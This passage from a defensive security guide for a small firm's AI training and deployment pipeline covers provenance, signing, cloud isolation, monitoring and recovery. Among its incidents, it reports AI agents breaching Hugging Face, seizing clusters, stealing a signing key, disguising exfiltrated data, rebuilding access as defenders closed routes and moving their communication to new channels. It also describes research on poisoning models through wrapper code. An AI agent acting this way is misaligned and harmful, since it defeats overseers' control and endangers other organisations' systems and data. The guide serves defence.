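| An extra Python file in the folder | The server rejects the release because the file isn't listed |
| The whole release, replaced by release 5 | Every hash and the signature pass, but the release number is wrong |
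| The deployment script itself | Perhaps nothing, because the intruder can delete the check |

The last row is the weak point of the design. The deployment script needs the same protection as the owner accounts, and changes to it should take effect only after the cloud administrator approves them. The firm also needs a clear procedure for failed checks. If a release fails late on a Friday, an engineer under pressure will look for a way to skip the check, so the firm should agree in advance that the old model stays in service until Monday.

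### SLSA levels and AI bills of materials

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a public standard for provenance. SLSA's *Build* describes the levels for the build process. Above level 0, which requires nothing, they are:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build took place | Mistakes; an attacker can easily forge the record |
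| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A build service that keeps builds from influencing each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

An attack in May 2026 exploited the gap between levels 2 and 3. SLSA (2026) describes how attackers published 84 malicious package files across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. They opened a pull request whose code ran with the project's permissions. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of downloads that different build jobs shared. The genuine release job later loaded those files, and the code in them stole the job's identity token from memory and published the malicious packages.

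Each malicious package had a valid provenance record naming the right project, workflow and branch. Some reports called the records level 3, but SLSA puts the system at level 2 and argues that a true level 3 service would have blocked the poisoned cache. SLSA is defending its own standard, but the argument is convincing because level 3 explicitly forbids one build from planting entries in another's cache. SLSA also concedes that the standard doesn't cover the unsafe pull-request setting. A simple alarm for build runs that publish a package but end in failure would also have helped, because both runs that published malicious packages ended that way and normal releases usually don't.

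The example firm doesn't publish packages, so it has little reason to pursue a SLSA level. Its provenance record is close to level 1, with two ideas borrowed from level 3. The control script writes the record from outside the training job, and the release job doesn't share a cache with jobs that test proposed changes. Removing the shared cache takes a few minutes and makes each release slightly slower. GitHub can create signed records for container images, but for private repositories it has limited this to its enterprise plan, and these records wouldn't cover a model trained on a rented GPU machine.

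An AI bill of materials lists everything in an AI system, including models, datasets, packages and their licences, in a format that other companies' software can read. One such format, SPDX, is an international standard. CoSAI considered it for model signatures but judged that it does more than a signature needs. The firm's manifest and lock file already contain most of this information, and the firm can search the lock file in seconds to check whether LiteLLM is installed. It can wait to produce a formal bill of materials until a large customer asks for one, then generate most of it with a free tool.

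### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature doesn't prove that the files are safe. A dataset that already contained poisoned records when the engineers approved it will pass every later signature check.

LiteLLM's October release is an example of the problem. Dholakia had announced image signing that spring so users could verify that an image came from the company. A customer who checked the malicious image's signature would have found it valid because, as LiteLLM acknowledged, its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the release.

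The company's later move to keyless signing would probably not have changed this. The intruder ran the genuine release workflow, so Sigstore would have issued a certificate for the identity that customers now check. Keyless signing does simplify recovery. Because it used a key before, LiteLLM has to tell customers to trust that key only on images published before the malicious release, and customers must look up the publication date of each old image.

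The Source Track added in the current version of SLSA might have helped. According to SLSA, it can record whether a repository's protections were active and whether a change had the required review. The intruder had switched those protections off. A customer who required such a record could have rejected the release, but only if LiteLLM had published one and the customer's software had checked it.

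The example firm's procedure is more secure because a person signs each release after logging in to a separate account. An intruder with every token in GitHub could prepare a malicious model but could not sign it as the second engineer. The intruder would have to deceive that engineer, which is easier if signing has become a habit at the end of a long checklist.

Signatures also protect only the files they cover. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, left models' weights unchanged but altered a settings file and the wrapper, the code that builds the prompt and processes the answer. If the wrapper found both a hidden marker in its own text and matching values in the settings, it changed the model's answer before the user saw it. Each file looked harmless when inspected alone.

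The researchers tested this on 15 models, mostly by adding a harmless banner to the answers. In the five deployments they examined most closely, the added content appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. Accuracy on a standard test of telling positive text from negative fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%, so a firm that looked at test scores would not have noticed the change.

When signatures covered the weights but not the wrapper and settings, the attack still succeeded 75% to 82% of the time. Arif and colleagues attribute success rates below 100% to how programs displayed, parsed or filtered the answers. The drop is not evidence that partial signing protects a model, because the trigger works the same way every time and a signature can't affect a file it doesn't cover.

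They conclude that signing the complete bundle blocks the attack, which is true if an honest person signs it before an attacker changes it. But in their scenario, a malicious developer publishes the altered bundle and could sign it too. The full version of the attack also needs a secret key on the victim's server, and an intruder who can put one there may already be able to change the chatbot more directly.

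The example firm's wrapper is the part of its booking software that adds the system prompt and blocks bank account numbers in answers. If the firm signed only the weights, an intruder could remove that block unnoticed, so the manifest for release 7 also includes the serving image and the prompt. Each change to the wrapper needs a new signed manifest. If the firm keeps the wrapper in its own small image, changes elsewhere, such as a new button on the website, don't require another signature.

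### Hardware attestation and confidential computing

All of these checks run on a rented computer, and someone with deeper control of that computer could falsify the results. Hardware attestation addresses this. When the machine starts, it calculates hashes of the software it loads, and the processor signs them with a key built into the chip. The firm compares the signed report with the values it expects and releases the decryption key for its model only if they match. Confidential computing adds encrypted memory, so the cloud provider's staff can't read or alter a running program.

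Large providers rent machines with these features, including some with GPUs, but the choice is narrower and the price is often higher. The greater burden is on the engineer who has to work out the expected values, revise them after every system update and diagnose failures that few people understand. That could easily take weeks, and a mistake can lock the firm out of its own model. CoSAI still treats combining model signing with confidential computing as a subject for research.

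Confidential computing would bring the example firm little benefit. The intruders at LiteLLM and Hugging Face used stolen credentials, unsafe file handling and excessive permissions, without needing to break into the cloud provider's hardware. If a training image contained a malicious package that the firm had approved, the processor would still sign an accurate report about that image. Confidential computing is worth considering if a customer's contract requires protection from the cloud provider. In that case, the firm should look for a managed service before building its own.

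Secure boot is a simpler, related control that is practical now. It checks the signatures on a machine's startup software, and Google Cloud and Azure include it at no extra charge on many machines. Engineers sometimes switch it off because a GPU driver won't load, but choosing a ready-made machine image with a signed driver usually solves the problem.

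## Which cloud settings matter most for training and deployment?

The cloud provider secures the hardware, but the example firm decides who can reach its machines, where those machines can connect and how much they can cost. At Hugging Face, the agent reached several clusters through one conversion worker. A few settings, most of them free, can stop a mistake on one machine from exposing others.

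### Three cloud accounts

A cloud account is a separate space with its own machines, storage, permissions and bill, and several people may log in to it. AWS calls it an account, Google Cloud a project and Microsoft Azure a subscription. Programs in one account normally can't use anything in another unless somebody grants permission.

| Account | What it holds | Who can connect to it | Where its machines can connect |
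|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Notebooks, test machines for unfamiliar models, disposable import workers; no customer records | Engineers, after logging in to the cloud | Package index and model hub; import workers nowhere |
| Training | Support records, the starting model, training jobs, new models awaiting approval | Engineers, after logging in to the cloud | The firm's own storage |
| Production | Approved releases, the chatbot server, hotels' bookings | Customers, through the chatbot's address only | The booking database, the firm's storage and any named outside service the chatbot needs |

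If an engineer leaves a notebook open to the internet in the experiments account, a stranger can waste the firm's money but can't read the support records. A malicious package in a training job can read those records and spoil the next model, but it can't change the chatbot customers are using, because nothing in training has permission to write to production. Instead, the release job in production fetches an approved model from the training account.

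A fourth account is for billing and for setting rules for the others. On AWS, these rules don't apply to the fourth account, so the firm should run nothing there and sign in to it only with the separate owner login.

AWS doesn't charge for extra accounts, and setting them up takes about a day. A firm that already runs everything in one account can leave production where it is and move the experiments out first. The separation fails if an engineer's laptop holds an administrator session for all three accounts, or if someone temporarily lets an experiment read real records and forgets to remove the permission.

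Storage also needs a block on public access. AWS can apply one to every bucket in an account, and it holds even if an engineer later marks a bucket as public by mistake. Turning it on takes minutes. It keeps out people who have no credentials, but it doesn't stop someone using stolen ones.

### Outbound connections

A training machine rarely needs internet access if its container image already holds every package. It still needs to reach the storage bucket, which it can do through a private endpoint, a route that stays inside the provider's network. AWS offers one free for its main storage service. The usual mistake is to leave the endpoint's default rule in place, which allows connections to any customer's bucket, including an attacker's. The rule should allow only the firm's own buckets.

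The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 is a good test of this limit. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found two programs in it. One collected credentials and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's. The other looked up a server address in a file on GitHub every hour, ran the theft again and downloaded new code from that server. On a machine with no route to the internet, both would have failed. If the firm had allowed connections only to GitHub, the second program could have retrieved the server's address but not connected to it. In either case, malicious code could still have altered the records or the model on the machine.

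The chatbot server may need to reach a few outside services. These are harder to allow by domain name because ordinary cloud firewalls filter by IP address, and large services change their addresses often. A managed firewall that filters by name can cost a few hundred dollars a month. A small proxy server can do the same for perhaps ten dollars, but an engineer has to maintain it. The experiments account has to reach PyPI and Hugging Face, where an attacker can also receive stolen data, so keeping anything valuable out of that account is better protection than filtering its traffic.

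### How strangers find an exposed service

Engineers control much of their AI software through web pages. A notebook runs whatever code someone types into the browser, a cluster dashboard starts jobs on a group of machines, and a model server answers prompts. These programs are often meant to run on a trusted network, and some don't require a password unless an engineer sets one.

Exposed AI servers are easy to find. A program can try all of the about 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the internet's older address system, and recognise AI software by how it replies. Censys (2026), a company that runs such scans, found that exposed AI infrastructure grew 63% in nine months. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the count rose from 164,088 servers in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026.

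The largest group was 113,926 servers running n8n, a program that links AI models to other services and stores the credentials for them. Censys could read the version number on 89% of these servers, and 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. The typical server was about four months out of date.

Such counts are only a rough guide to how many firms are at risk. Censys acknowledges that exposure doesn't prove an intruder can get in, and some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers. Censys' earlier study *Ollama Drama* covered Ollama, a free program for running models. It found that over 70% of the machines matching its Ollama search in one Amazon network offered 49 or more services each, which real servers seldom do. Excluding such machines left about 10,600 exposed Ollama services.

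*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a VPN company's scan found 36,769 exposed AI services, only 2% of them behind a standard web login. Some of the others may check a key in another way, so the share that anyone could use is probably below 98%.

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that 32% of exposed Ollama hosts are on the largest clouds and another 32% are on telecom and home networks. A stranger who reaches an unprotected Ollama server can use its processor for free, delete a model, or save a different one under the same name.

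Other scanners look for leaked files instead of open programs. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek* describes scanners that pretend to be AI companies' web crawlers while requesting files that often expose passwords on badly configured websites. A firm shouldn't exempt visitors from its security rules based on the names they give.

### The attacks on Ray clusters

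Ray is a free framework for spreading AI work across many machines. Its dashboard runs the jobs it receives, so anyone who can reach an unprotected dashboard can run code on the whole cluster. Security databases list this as a vulnerability. Ray's developers dispute that because they intended Ray only for closely controlled networks, so no update fixed it for years.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025) describes a campaign against exposed Ray clusters that may have begun in September 2024. The attackers sent a small test job to addresses across the internet, and any dashboard that ran the job contacted the attackers. They then used Ray's scheduler to start cryptocurrency miners on every machine in each captured cluster, and used the captured clusters to search for more.

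The attackers preferred machines with expensive GPUs. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. They also took database passwords from the settings of running jobs. One server gave them access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets, which they could have copied or, depending on the permissions, changed. On one cluster, the dashboard showed no GPU activity while a hidden miner was using 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory, so engineers can't rely on the dashboard to detect a break-in.

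Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 200,000 exposed Ray servers, up from a few thousand in early 2024. They note that some are honeypots but don't estimate how many. That omission and Censys's experience with Ollama are reasons to treat the total with caution. The evidence that attackers took over real clusters is much stronger.

Ray version 2.52.0, released eight days after that report, can require a secret token from anyone who submits a job. An engineer switches this on by setting `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`. It was still optional as of August 2026, according to *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), published by the company that develops Ray. Ray's documentation warns that the token travels as readable text over an unencrypted connection, so it doesn't make a public dashboard safe.

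Saglam also describes a separate flaw that Ray 2.52.0 fixed. If an engineer ran an older version on a laptop and opened a malicious page in Firefox or Safari, an attacker could take control of the laptop, even if the dashboard was never on the internet. Almost nine months after the fix, the US cyber-security agency, CISA, added it to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting.

The example firm trains on one machine at a time and has no need for a Ray cluster, so an engineer should check whether another package has started one. For any administration page it does need, the firm can follow the same routine:

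1. The engineer sets the program to accept connections only from its own machine. Many setup guides use the address 0.0.0.0, which accepts them from every network the machine is on.
2. The cloud firewall blocks all incoming connections to the machine. This rule belongs in the provider's settings because Docker, the common container program, can open a port that the machine's own firewall appears to block.
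3. To use the page, the engineer logs in to the cloud with a passkey and opens a tunnel, an encrypted connection that makes the remote page appear on the engineer's own computer. Large providers offer this at little or no cost.
4. The engineer then tries the machine's public address from a phone with its Wi-Fi off. The page should not load.

This takes about an hour for the first machine and minutes for later ones. It fails when somebody opens a port for a demonstration and doesn't close it, so the phone test is worth repeating every month.

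### Credentials from the metadata service

If the firm attaches a cloud identity to its training machine, a malicious package in the training job can get temporary credentials from the metadata service, as the agent did at Hugging Face. An attacker can normally use these credentials from any computer until they expire.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the October malware did this on cloud machines. Four settings limit the danger to different degrees.

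AWS's newer version of the metadata service requires a program to request a session token before it can retrieve anything else. This stops many attacks in which an outsider gets a web server to fetch an internal address, because the outsider usually can't make the server send the token request. It doesn't protect against code already running on the machine. An engineer should still require the newer version everywhere. The change takes minutes, but they should first check that no old software depends on the previous version.

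AWS can also limit the service's replies to one network step. A container on its own internal network is two steps away, so the reply never reaches it. A container that shares the machine's network, which engineers sometimes choose to make training faster, can still receive the reply.

The firm can set an access rule that accepts the machine's identity only when requests come from the firm's own network, so credentials copied to a thief's computer fail. The rule needs careful testing because some of the provider's own services connect from other addresses.

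The most complete protection is to attach no cloud identity to the training machine, so that the metadata service has no credentials to return. The machine does not need an identity in the procedure for release 7, because the control script already copies the records to it and can collect the finished weights the same way. The metadata service may still return the machine's startup script to any program that requests it, so that script should not contain passwords.

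### Theft of AI computing

Criminals who steal a cloud credential can run AI models on the victim's account and leave the victim with the bill, which is known as LLMjacking. Martin reports that Wiz recognised this pattern in the October attack on LiteLLM, when somebody began trying stolen AWS credentials on Amazon's AI models within about four and a half hours of the malicious package being uploaded to PyPI. The package had been removed less than three hours earlier.

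A budget alert would probably have come too late to prevent the first losses. AWS typically updates its budget data every eight to twelve hours, so an email about the afternoon's spending may arrive the next morning. An ordinary cloud budget only sends alerts and does not cap spending, though many firms believe it does.

| Setting | Does it stop the spending? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Budget alert | No, it only reports a cost | The figures are hours old, and perhaps nobody reads the email |
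| Budget with an automatic action | Yes, after the same delay | It can shut down the chatbot too |
| GPU quota | Yes, above the permitted number of machines | A thief with enough rights can ask for an increase |
| Rule against hosted AI models | Yes, before any cost arises | Any model that the firm exempts remains usable |
| Regional restriction | Yes, outside the approved regions | It has no effect in the firm's own region |
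| Prepaid balance without automatic top-up | Yes, when the money runs out | A thief can spend all of it, and the service then stops for customers |

The rule against hosted models would have been the best defence against what Wiz observed. A cloud account can often call dozens of models that its owner has never used. The example firm runs its own chatbot model and doesn't need Amazon's, so it can block Amazon's models in all three accounts with one organisation-wide rule. A firm that uses one of them can allow that model in production only.

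Quotas limit the loss when someone steals GPU time. Suppose a thief starts 64 GPUs at 6 p.m. on Friday and an engineer notices at 9 a.m. on Monday. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of the A100, a common GPU for AI work, at $3 to $4 an hour. At $3.50, the firm would lose $14,112 over the 63 hours. If its quota allowed only the eight GPUs it normally uses, it would lose $1,764. Quotas usually apply to each region separately, so the firm should also block the regions it doesn't use. Some hosted models pass requests between regions automatically, and a strict block can break them.

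An AWS budget can automatically block new machines or stop those already running. On Google Cloud, a firm can write a small program to switch off billing when a budget alert arrives, but this shuts down everything in the project and can destroy data. The example firm can use automatic shutdown in the experiments account, where an interruption does little harm, and rely on quotas and alerts in production.

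The firm should set all of these rules from the account that pays the bills, so that an attacker with full control of the experiments account can't remove them. Setting them up takes an afternoon.

### Gateways that store every key

A gateway such as LiteLLM adds the right provider's key to each request that a firm's programs send to an AI model. This makes it easier to compare models and track costs, but it puts every provider's key in one place. The October malware searched LiteLLM gateways' databases for these keys. A gateway also handles every prompt and reply, so an intruder who controls it could read customers' messages or change the replies without touching the model.

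Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that were reachable from the public internet. Of these, 9.6%, or about 295, either accepted the default master key from the documentation or required no key. In unpatched versions, a gateway with no authentication gave every visitor administrator rights, which allowed them to run code on the server. The sample excludes gateways on private networks, so the share among all LiteLLM gateways may be quite different.

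Another feature lets administrators forward requests to any address, including the cloud's metadata service. LiteLLM's developers don't consider this a flaw and haven't changed it, so an intruder with the master key may be able to move from the gateway to the cloud account behind it.

Attackers are already looking for these systems. Wiz's honeypots recorded break-ins to LiteLLM, cryptocurrency mining and attempts to steal credentials from live AI systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*. The flaw that exposed LiteLLM's database was exploited within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. Weekly updates would have been too slow to protect a public gateway, but most attackers would have been unable to reach a gateway on a private network.

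A firm that uses one or two providers can do without a gateway by giving each program its own provider key with a separate spending limit. An engineer can then revoke one key without disturbing the others. If the firm does need a gateway, it should run it in a separate cloud account with no public address, a long random master key, and an identity that can only call the approved models. Each program that uses the gateway should get its own key with a small budget, which limits what a thief can spend with a stolen key. An intruder who takes over the gateway still gets every provider's key, so somebody needs a list of those keys and must be able to revoke them all within an hour.

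### Managed services, cloud machines and cheaper GPUs

The example firm can rent computing power for training in several ways. A managed training service, such as Amazon SageMaker, starts machines for one job and removes them afterwards, while an ordinary cloud machine runs until somebody deletes it. Smaller companies and online marketplaces rent out GPUs for less, but their security varies widely, so the last column of the table describes what a firm should be prepared to find.

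| | Managed training service | Ordinary cloud machine | Cheaper GPU rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | New machines for each job | A separate virtual machine, which may hold old data and keys between jobs | Sometimes only a container on a shared computer; on a marketplace, its owner may be a stranger |
| Patching | The provider updates the machine; the firm updates its own container image | The firm updates the operating system and everything on it | The firm updates its image and depends on the owner for the rest |
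| Logs | A record of each job, its settings and who started it | A record of who started the machine; the firm has to collect what happens inside | Perhaps only a billing history |
| Credentials | A narrow identity for each job | An identity for the whole machine | Often none, so engineers copy keys by hand |
| Work left for the firm | Data, packages, permissions | The same, plus firewall, updates and deletion | The same, plus checking the company's terms and moving data safely |

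A managed service still runs the firm's own code, so a malicious package can damage the model. But SageMaker's network isolation setting cuts the training program off from the network and withholds cloud credentials from it, while the service itself copies the data in and the model out. This gives the firm most of the protection that the outbound rules and metadata settings provide on an ordinary machine. The setting is off by default, and training programs that send progress reports to an outside website won't work with it on.

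The cheaper GPU rental saves little money for the risk and work it adds. Suppose a training run uses eight GPUs for six hours and the cheaper company charges $2 less per GPU-hour. The firm saves $96 per release, but its support records go to a computer whose owner may be able to read them, and an engineer has to create a key for the run and remember to revoke it. For a firm that trains a new model every month or two, the managed service is the better buy. The cheaper GPUs make sense for experiments with public or invented data, as long as nothing from those machines goes into a release.

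## How would a small firm notice tampering and recover from it?

A managed training service records who started each job, but nobody at the example firm can watch logs all day. A program can instead watch them for a few events that rarely happen in normal work, and alert an engineer when one does.

### Events worth an immediate alert

| Event | Where it appears | Usual innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
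| Somebody adds an administrator or owner | GitHub's audit log; the cloud activity log | A new engineer has started |
| Somebody switches off a protection, such as an approval rule or the logs themselves | The same two logs | An engineer loosened a rule to fix something |
| An approved dataset, model or manifest changes | The storage log; a failed hash check | Almost none, because approved files should never change |
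| A release starts outside the normal process | The build system's history; the cloud activity log | An urgent repair |
| Somebody tries a decoy credential | A message from the service that issued it | An engineer came across it and was curious |
| A GPU machine starts when no training is due, or spending jumps | The cloud activity log within minutes; the bill hours later | A forgotten experiment |

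AWS's cloud activity log, CloudTrail, records changes to permissions, machines and settings. AWS can forward entries that match an alert to a phone or an email address, and GitHub can notify an outside program when somebody changes members or branch rules. CloudTrail doesn't record changes to individual files in a bucket unless the firm switches this on and pays a small fee per event, which comes to very little for a bucket that few programs write to. Setting up all six alerts takes an engineer a day or two.

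If LiteLLM's engineers had received an alert like this when the intruder turned off their approval rules, they could have withdrawn the malicious October release much sooner.

Alerts should go to the phones of both engineers and the founder, not to a chat channel. Each alert needs a written first step that whoever is awake can take without judging how serious the event is. If an alert goes off every week for an innocent reason, people will stop reading it, so an engineer should narrow it or remove it. Adding a dummy administrator once a month quickly tests whether alerts still reach the phones.

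### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or canary token, is an access key that grants no access and that no program uses. Anyone who tries it is almost certainly doing something unauthorised, so false alarms are rare. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *CISA urges business to deploy decoys, lures, and honeypots to catch hackers* that the US cyber-security agency now recommends decoys to businesses. Tracebit's *CISA's new decoy guidance* suggests starting with a single decoy and an alert that staff know how to handle. Tracebit sells decoys, but free ones are available and take minutes to create.

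Thieves look for credentials in predictable places. According to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026), one credential-stealing worm now searches 469 locations, including build tools and the settings for cloud services and AI tools. The example firm can put a decoy AWS key in the usual credentials file on each engineer's laptop and another among the build system's secrets. If every decoy is different, the firm can also tell from the alert where the theft happened. Someone tried stolen AWS credentials within hours of LiteLLM's October release, so a decoy on an infected machine might well have alerted the machine's owner the same day.

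Decoys can also expose a break-in at a supplier. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes placing them in two million prompts to AI services, which revealed three breaches at providers. A small firm can't work at that scale, but it can leave one decoy key in a helpdesk record that nobody has a reason to open. The copying script must skip that record, or the key will end up in the training data.

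A decoy key reveals an intruder only if they try to use it. It won't help against someone who needs no key because they poison the training data through ordinary support tickets.

### Logs that an administrator can't delete

At LiteLLM, the records of the intruder's first workflow runs soon disappeared. An intruder with administrator rights can usually delete any log stored in the same account, and often switch off logging. Without the logs, a firm can't tell which files the intruder changed, so it has to distrust all of them.

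AWS and GitHub keep some free records that a customer can't edit. AWS holds 90 days of account changes, and GitHub keeps most audit entries for 180 days. The AWS record leaves out changes to individual files, and neither record includes what a program did inside a training machine.

The firm should therefore copy its logs to another cloud account that holds nothing else, and lock them with write-once storage. A rule applied from the billing account can stop administrators of the other accounts from switching off the copying. Setup takes about half a day, and storage should cost no more than a few dollars a month.

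It is reasonable to keep activity and storage logs for a year. LiteLLM's exposed key went unused for 136 days, so an investigator with only 90 days of logs could not have checked the first 46 days, even if they had started on the day of the attack. The record of changes to training data should be kept longer if a model trained on that data is still in use, because poisoning may be discovered only after customers complain. Logs of network connections are bulkier, and keeping them for 90 days is usually enough. They can help show that something did not happen. According to noze, such logs let Hugging Face rule out a bulk copy of the internal database that the agent had read.

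### How Hugging Face noticed the intrusion

During the July 2026 attack, several of Hugging Face's security systems produced warnings, most of them weak on their own. The agent tried thousands of things that failed, and the route that worked was, in the company's words, "hidden inside the noise" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*). The AI model that Hugging Face uses to sort its security warnings connected them and exposed the intrusion.

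However, the system did not rate the connected warnings as critical, so it did not page the on-call staff and the company lost time, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026). Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agent went from running code on one worker to administering several clusters in less than 13 hours. Its last recorded action came more than 39 hours after that, at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, when staff had already cut its network access. Hugging Face says a severe warning now reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

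Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents on 27 June, twelve days before the first recorded action of the campaign against Hugging Face. The on-call staff traced it to an improvised message board the agents were using and decided the evaluation could continue. If the first step after an alert is written down in advance, whoever is on duty does not have to make this kind of judgement.

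Hugging Face used AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions and find out what the agent had done. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. The company first tried hosted models, which ZenML identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

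With GLM-5.2's help, the investigators worked out how the agent had disguised the data it was sending. A plain search of the logs had found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets, so a firm that revokes only the keys it can see in an attacker's traffic may miss most of those stolen. Hugging Face was also lucky to get evidence that few victims will have. According to Schneier on Security, it reconstructed the attack partly from the agent's own logs, which it had retrieved from an outside system the agent was using as a base.

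### What a firm without security staff can copy

The example firm needs a rota so that one of three people can be reached by phone at the weekend. It should have only a handful of alerts, so it doesn't need an AI system to connect thousands of warnings.

Elastic, which sells monitoring software, lists dozens of detection rules that match the Hugging Face attack, but many apply only to Kubernetes. Its general advice is more useful to a small firm: watch for the results of an attack instead of particular tools. For example, an alert can go off when somebody uses the training machine's credentials from an unfamiliar network, whatever program stole them.

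An attack on a small firm may leave only a few hundred relevant log entries. An engineer can search for the stolen credential's identifier to see what the attacker did with it. A hosted AI model can explain unfamiliar entries, once the engineer has removed any keys and customer details. noze advises choosing a second model in advance, in case the first refuses, and testing it before an emergency. A large open-weight model like GLM-5.2 needs a rented machine with several GPUs, at perhaps $30 an hour. A smaller model costs less but will make more mistakes, so the engineer should check its conclusions against the original entries. None of these models should have credentials, because an attacker can plant instructions in text that ends up in a log.

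Outside monitoring services offer what the firm can't easily provide itself, which is somebody awake at 3 a.m. They typically cost a firm this size a few hundred dollars a month. Many of them watch laptops and email but not GitHub, storage buckets or rented GPU machines, and probably none can recognise a poisoned support record. Before signing, the founder should ask:

- whether the service will read the firm's cloud and GitHub logs
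- whether its staff may disconnect a machine or suspend an account without waiting for permission
- whom they will phone, and how quickly

The service should be able to read logs and block activity, but not change data, releases or permissions. For the example firm, a service that can act at night is worth paying for. One that only forwards alerts by email adds little to the free alerts above.

### The order of recovery

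The order of the recovery steps matters because taking one too early can destroy evidence or give the intruder access to the replacements the firm has just put in place.

1. **Isolate.** An engineer uses the firewall to cut the affected machines off from the network but leaves them running, because switching a machine off erases its memory. All training and releases stop. If the firm revoked keys first, hostile code still connected to the internet could steal the new ones.
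2. **Preserve.** The engineer copies the disks, the current contents of the bucket and any logs that are not already locked, and records the hash of each copy. This must come before rebuilding, which would erase the evidence of what the intruder changed.
3. **Revoke from a clean machine.** The engineer uses a new or freshly reset laptop and the spare hardware key from the safe. Owner accounts come first, followed by anything that can issue other credentials.
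4. **Rebuild.** New machines start from the approved container image. Cleaning an infected machine is slower and less certain, because nobody can be sure of finding everything on it.
5. **Restore.** The control script copies back the datasets and models that match manifests approved before the attack. If the firm did this before revoking the stolen credentials, the intruder could simply change the files again.
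6. **Check the model.** Testing comes last because a result means little if somebody can still alter the model afterwards.

One exception is a credential that a thief is actively using to run up a bill or publish a release. The firm should disable it immediately, from the clean laptop if possible, then return to the sequence.

Revoking a stolen credential doesn't always lock the intruder out. The agent at Hugging Face stole a signing key and used it to create its own valid identity tokens, so cancelling the stolen tokens one by one would not have stopped it. On AWS, disabling a permanent key doesn't always cancel the temporary tokens already obtained with it, so the engineer has to end those sessions separately. Hugging Face replaced credentials even for clusters the agent had not directly accessed, and rebuilt its compromised core clusters from scratch. The example firm should likewise replace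 every credential that an affected machine could read, even if nobody can prove the intruder took it.

Partial repairs give an intruder time to find another route. On 4 July OpenAI revoked stolen credentials, deleted the agents' messages and fixed the flaw they had used. According to Willison's timeline, the agents were communicating by a new method on 8 July. At Hugging Face, the agent rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. This is why it makes sense to isolate all affected machines at the same time and keep alerts at their most sensitive for several weeks afterwards.

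On the first day, the founder also has to check whether the firm must report the intrusion. It may have a legal duty to do so if the intruder could read customers' messages, and European data-protection law can allow as little as 72 hours. A yearly rehearsal, in which the engineers restore one old release on a spare machine, takes an afternoon and usually reveals a missing permission.

### Nine days of write access to the training data

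Suppose somebody tries a decoy key from an engineer's laptop on 11 November. The firm checks its logs and finds that an intruder had been using another credential from the same laptop since 2 November. That credential gave write access to the cleaned support records, but not to GitHub, the helpdesk system, the control script or production. The firm has to decide what to do about three models.

| Model | History | Decision |
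|---|---|---|
| Release 7 | Data approved on 16 October; model signed on 20 October | Put back into service today |
| Release 8 | Data approved on 4 November; in service since 7 November | Withdraw today, then check its data |
| An experiment based on release 8 | Training began on 9 November | Stop it and keep a copy as evidence |

Release 7 is safe to restore because its data and weights date from before the intrusion and still match the signed manifest. The cloud administrator has to change the release number in the production settings, since the server otherwise rejects older releases.

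Release 8 also passes every hash check, but the second engineer approved its data two days after the intruder arrived, when the files may already have contained poisoned records. If release 8 had used the dataset approved in October, and the control script had confirmed the hashes on the training machine, the intruder's later changes to the bucket would not have affected it, and the firm could have kept the release in service.

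The engineers can find out whether the intruder changed the data for release 8:

1. They export the support records again from the helpdesk system, which the stolen credential could not open.
2. They run the approved cleaning script on the new export, on a clean machine.
3. They compare the result, record by record, with the dataset whose hash appears in release 8's provenance record.

If all the records match, the intruder did not poison release 8 through the training data, and release 8 can return to service. Suppose instead that 70 records differ, and the agent's reply in each now contains an unfamiliar web address. The firm has to retrain on the records from the new export. It should start from the original downloaded model, because further training on release 8 may leave the hidden behaviour in place. It can't use the experiment for the same reason.

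At $3.50 per GPU-hour, a six-hour run on eight GPUs costs $168, and reviewing the data takes another day or so. The firm should therefore retrain whenever the comparison leaves a difference nobody can explain. A firm that spends weeks and a large sum on each training run would have more reason to investigate first.

Release 8 answered customers for four days, so somebody should search those conversations for the web address found in the 70 altered records and contact any hotel that received it. They should also check support records from those days in case an agent pasted in one of the chatbot's answers, which would bring the poison into the next dataset.

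All of this depends on 2 November being the right date. If the logs went back only nine days, the first recorded use might not have been the first use, and the firm would need a manifest from before the credential could have leaked. A firm with no manifests or old versions would have to withdraw every model trained since that date and rebuild its dataset from the helpdesk system.

### What tests before release can reveal

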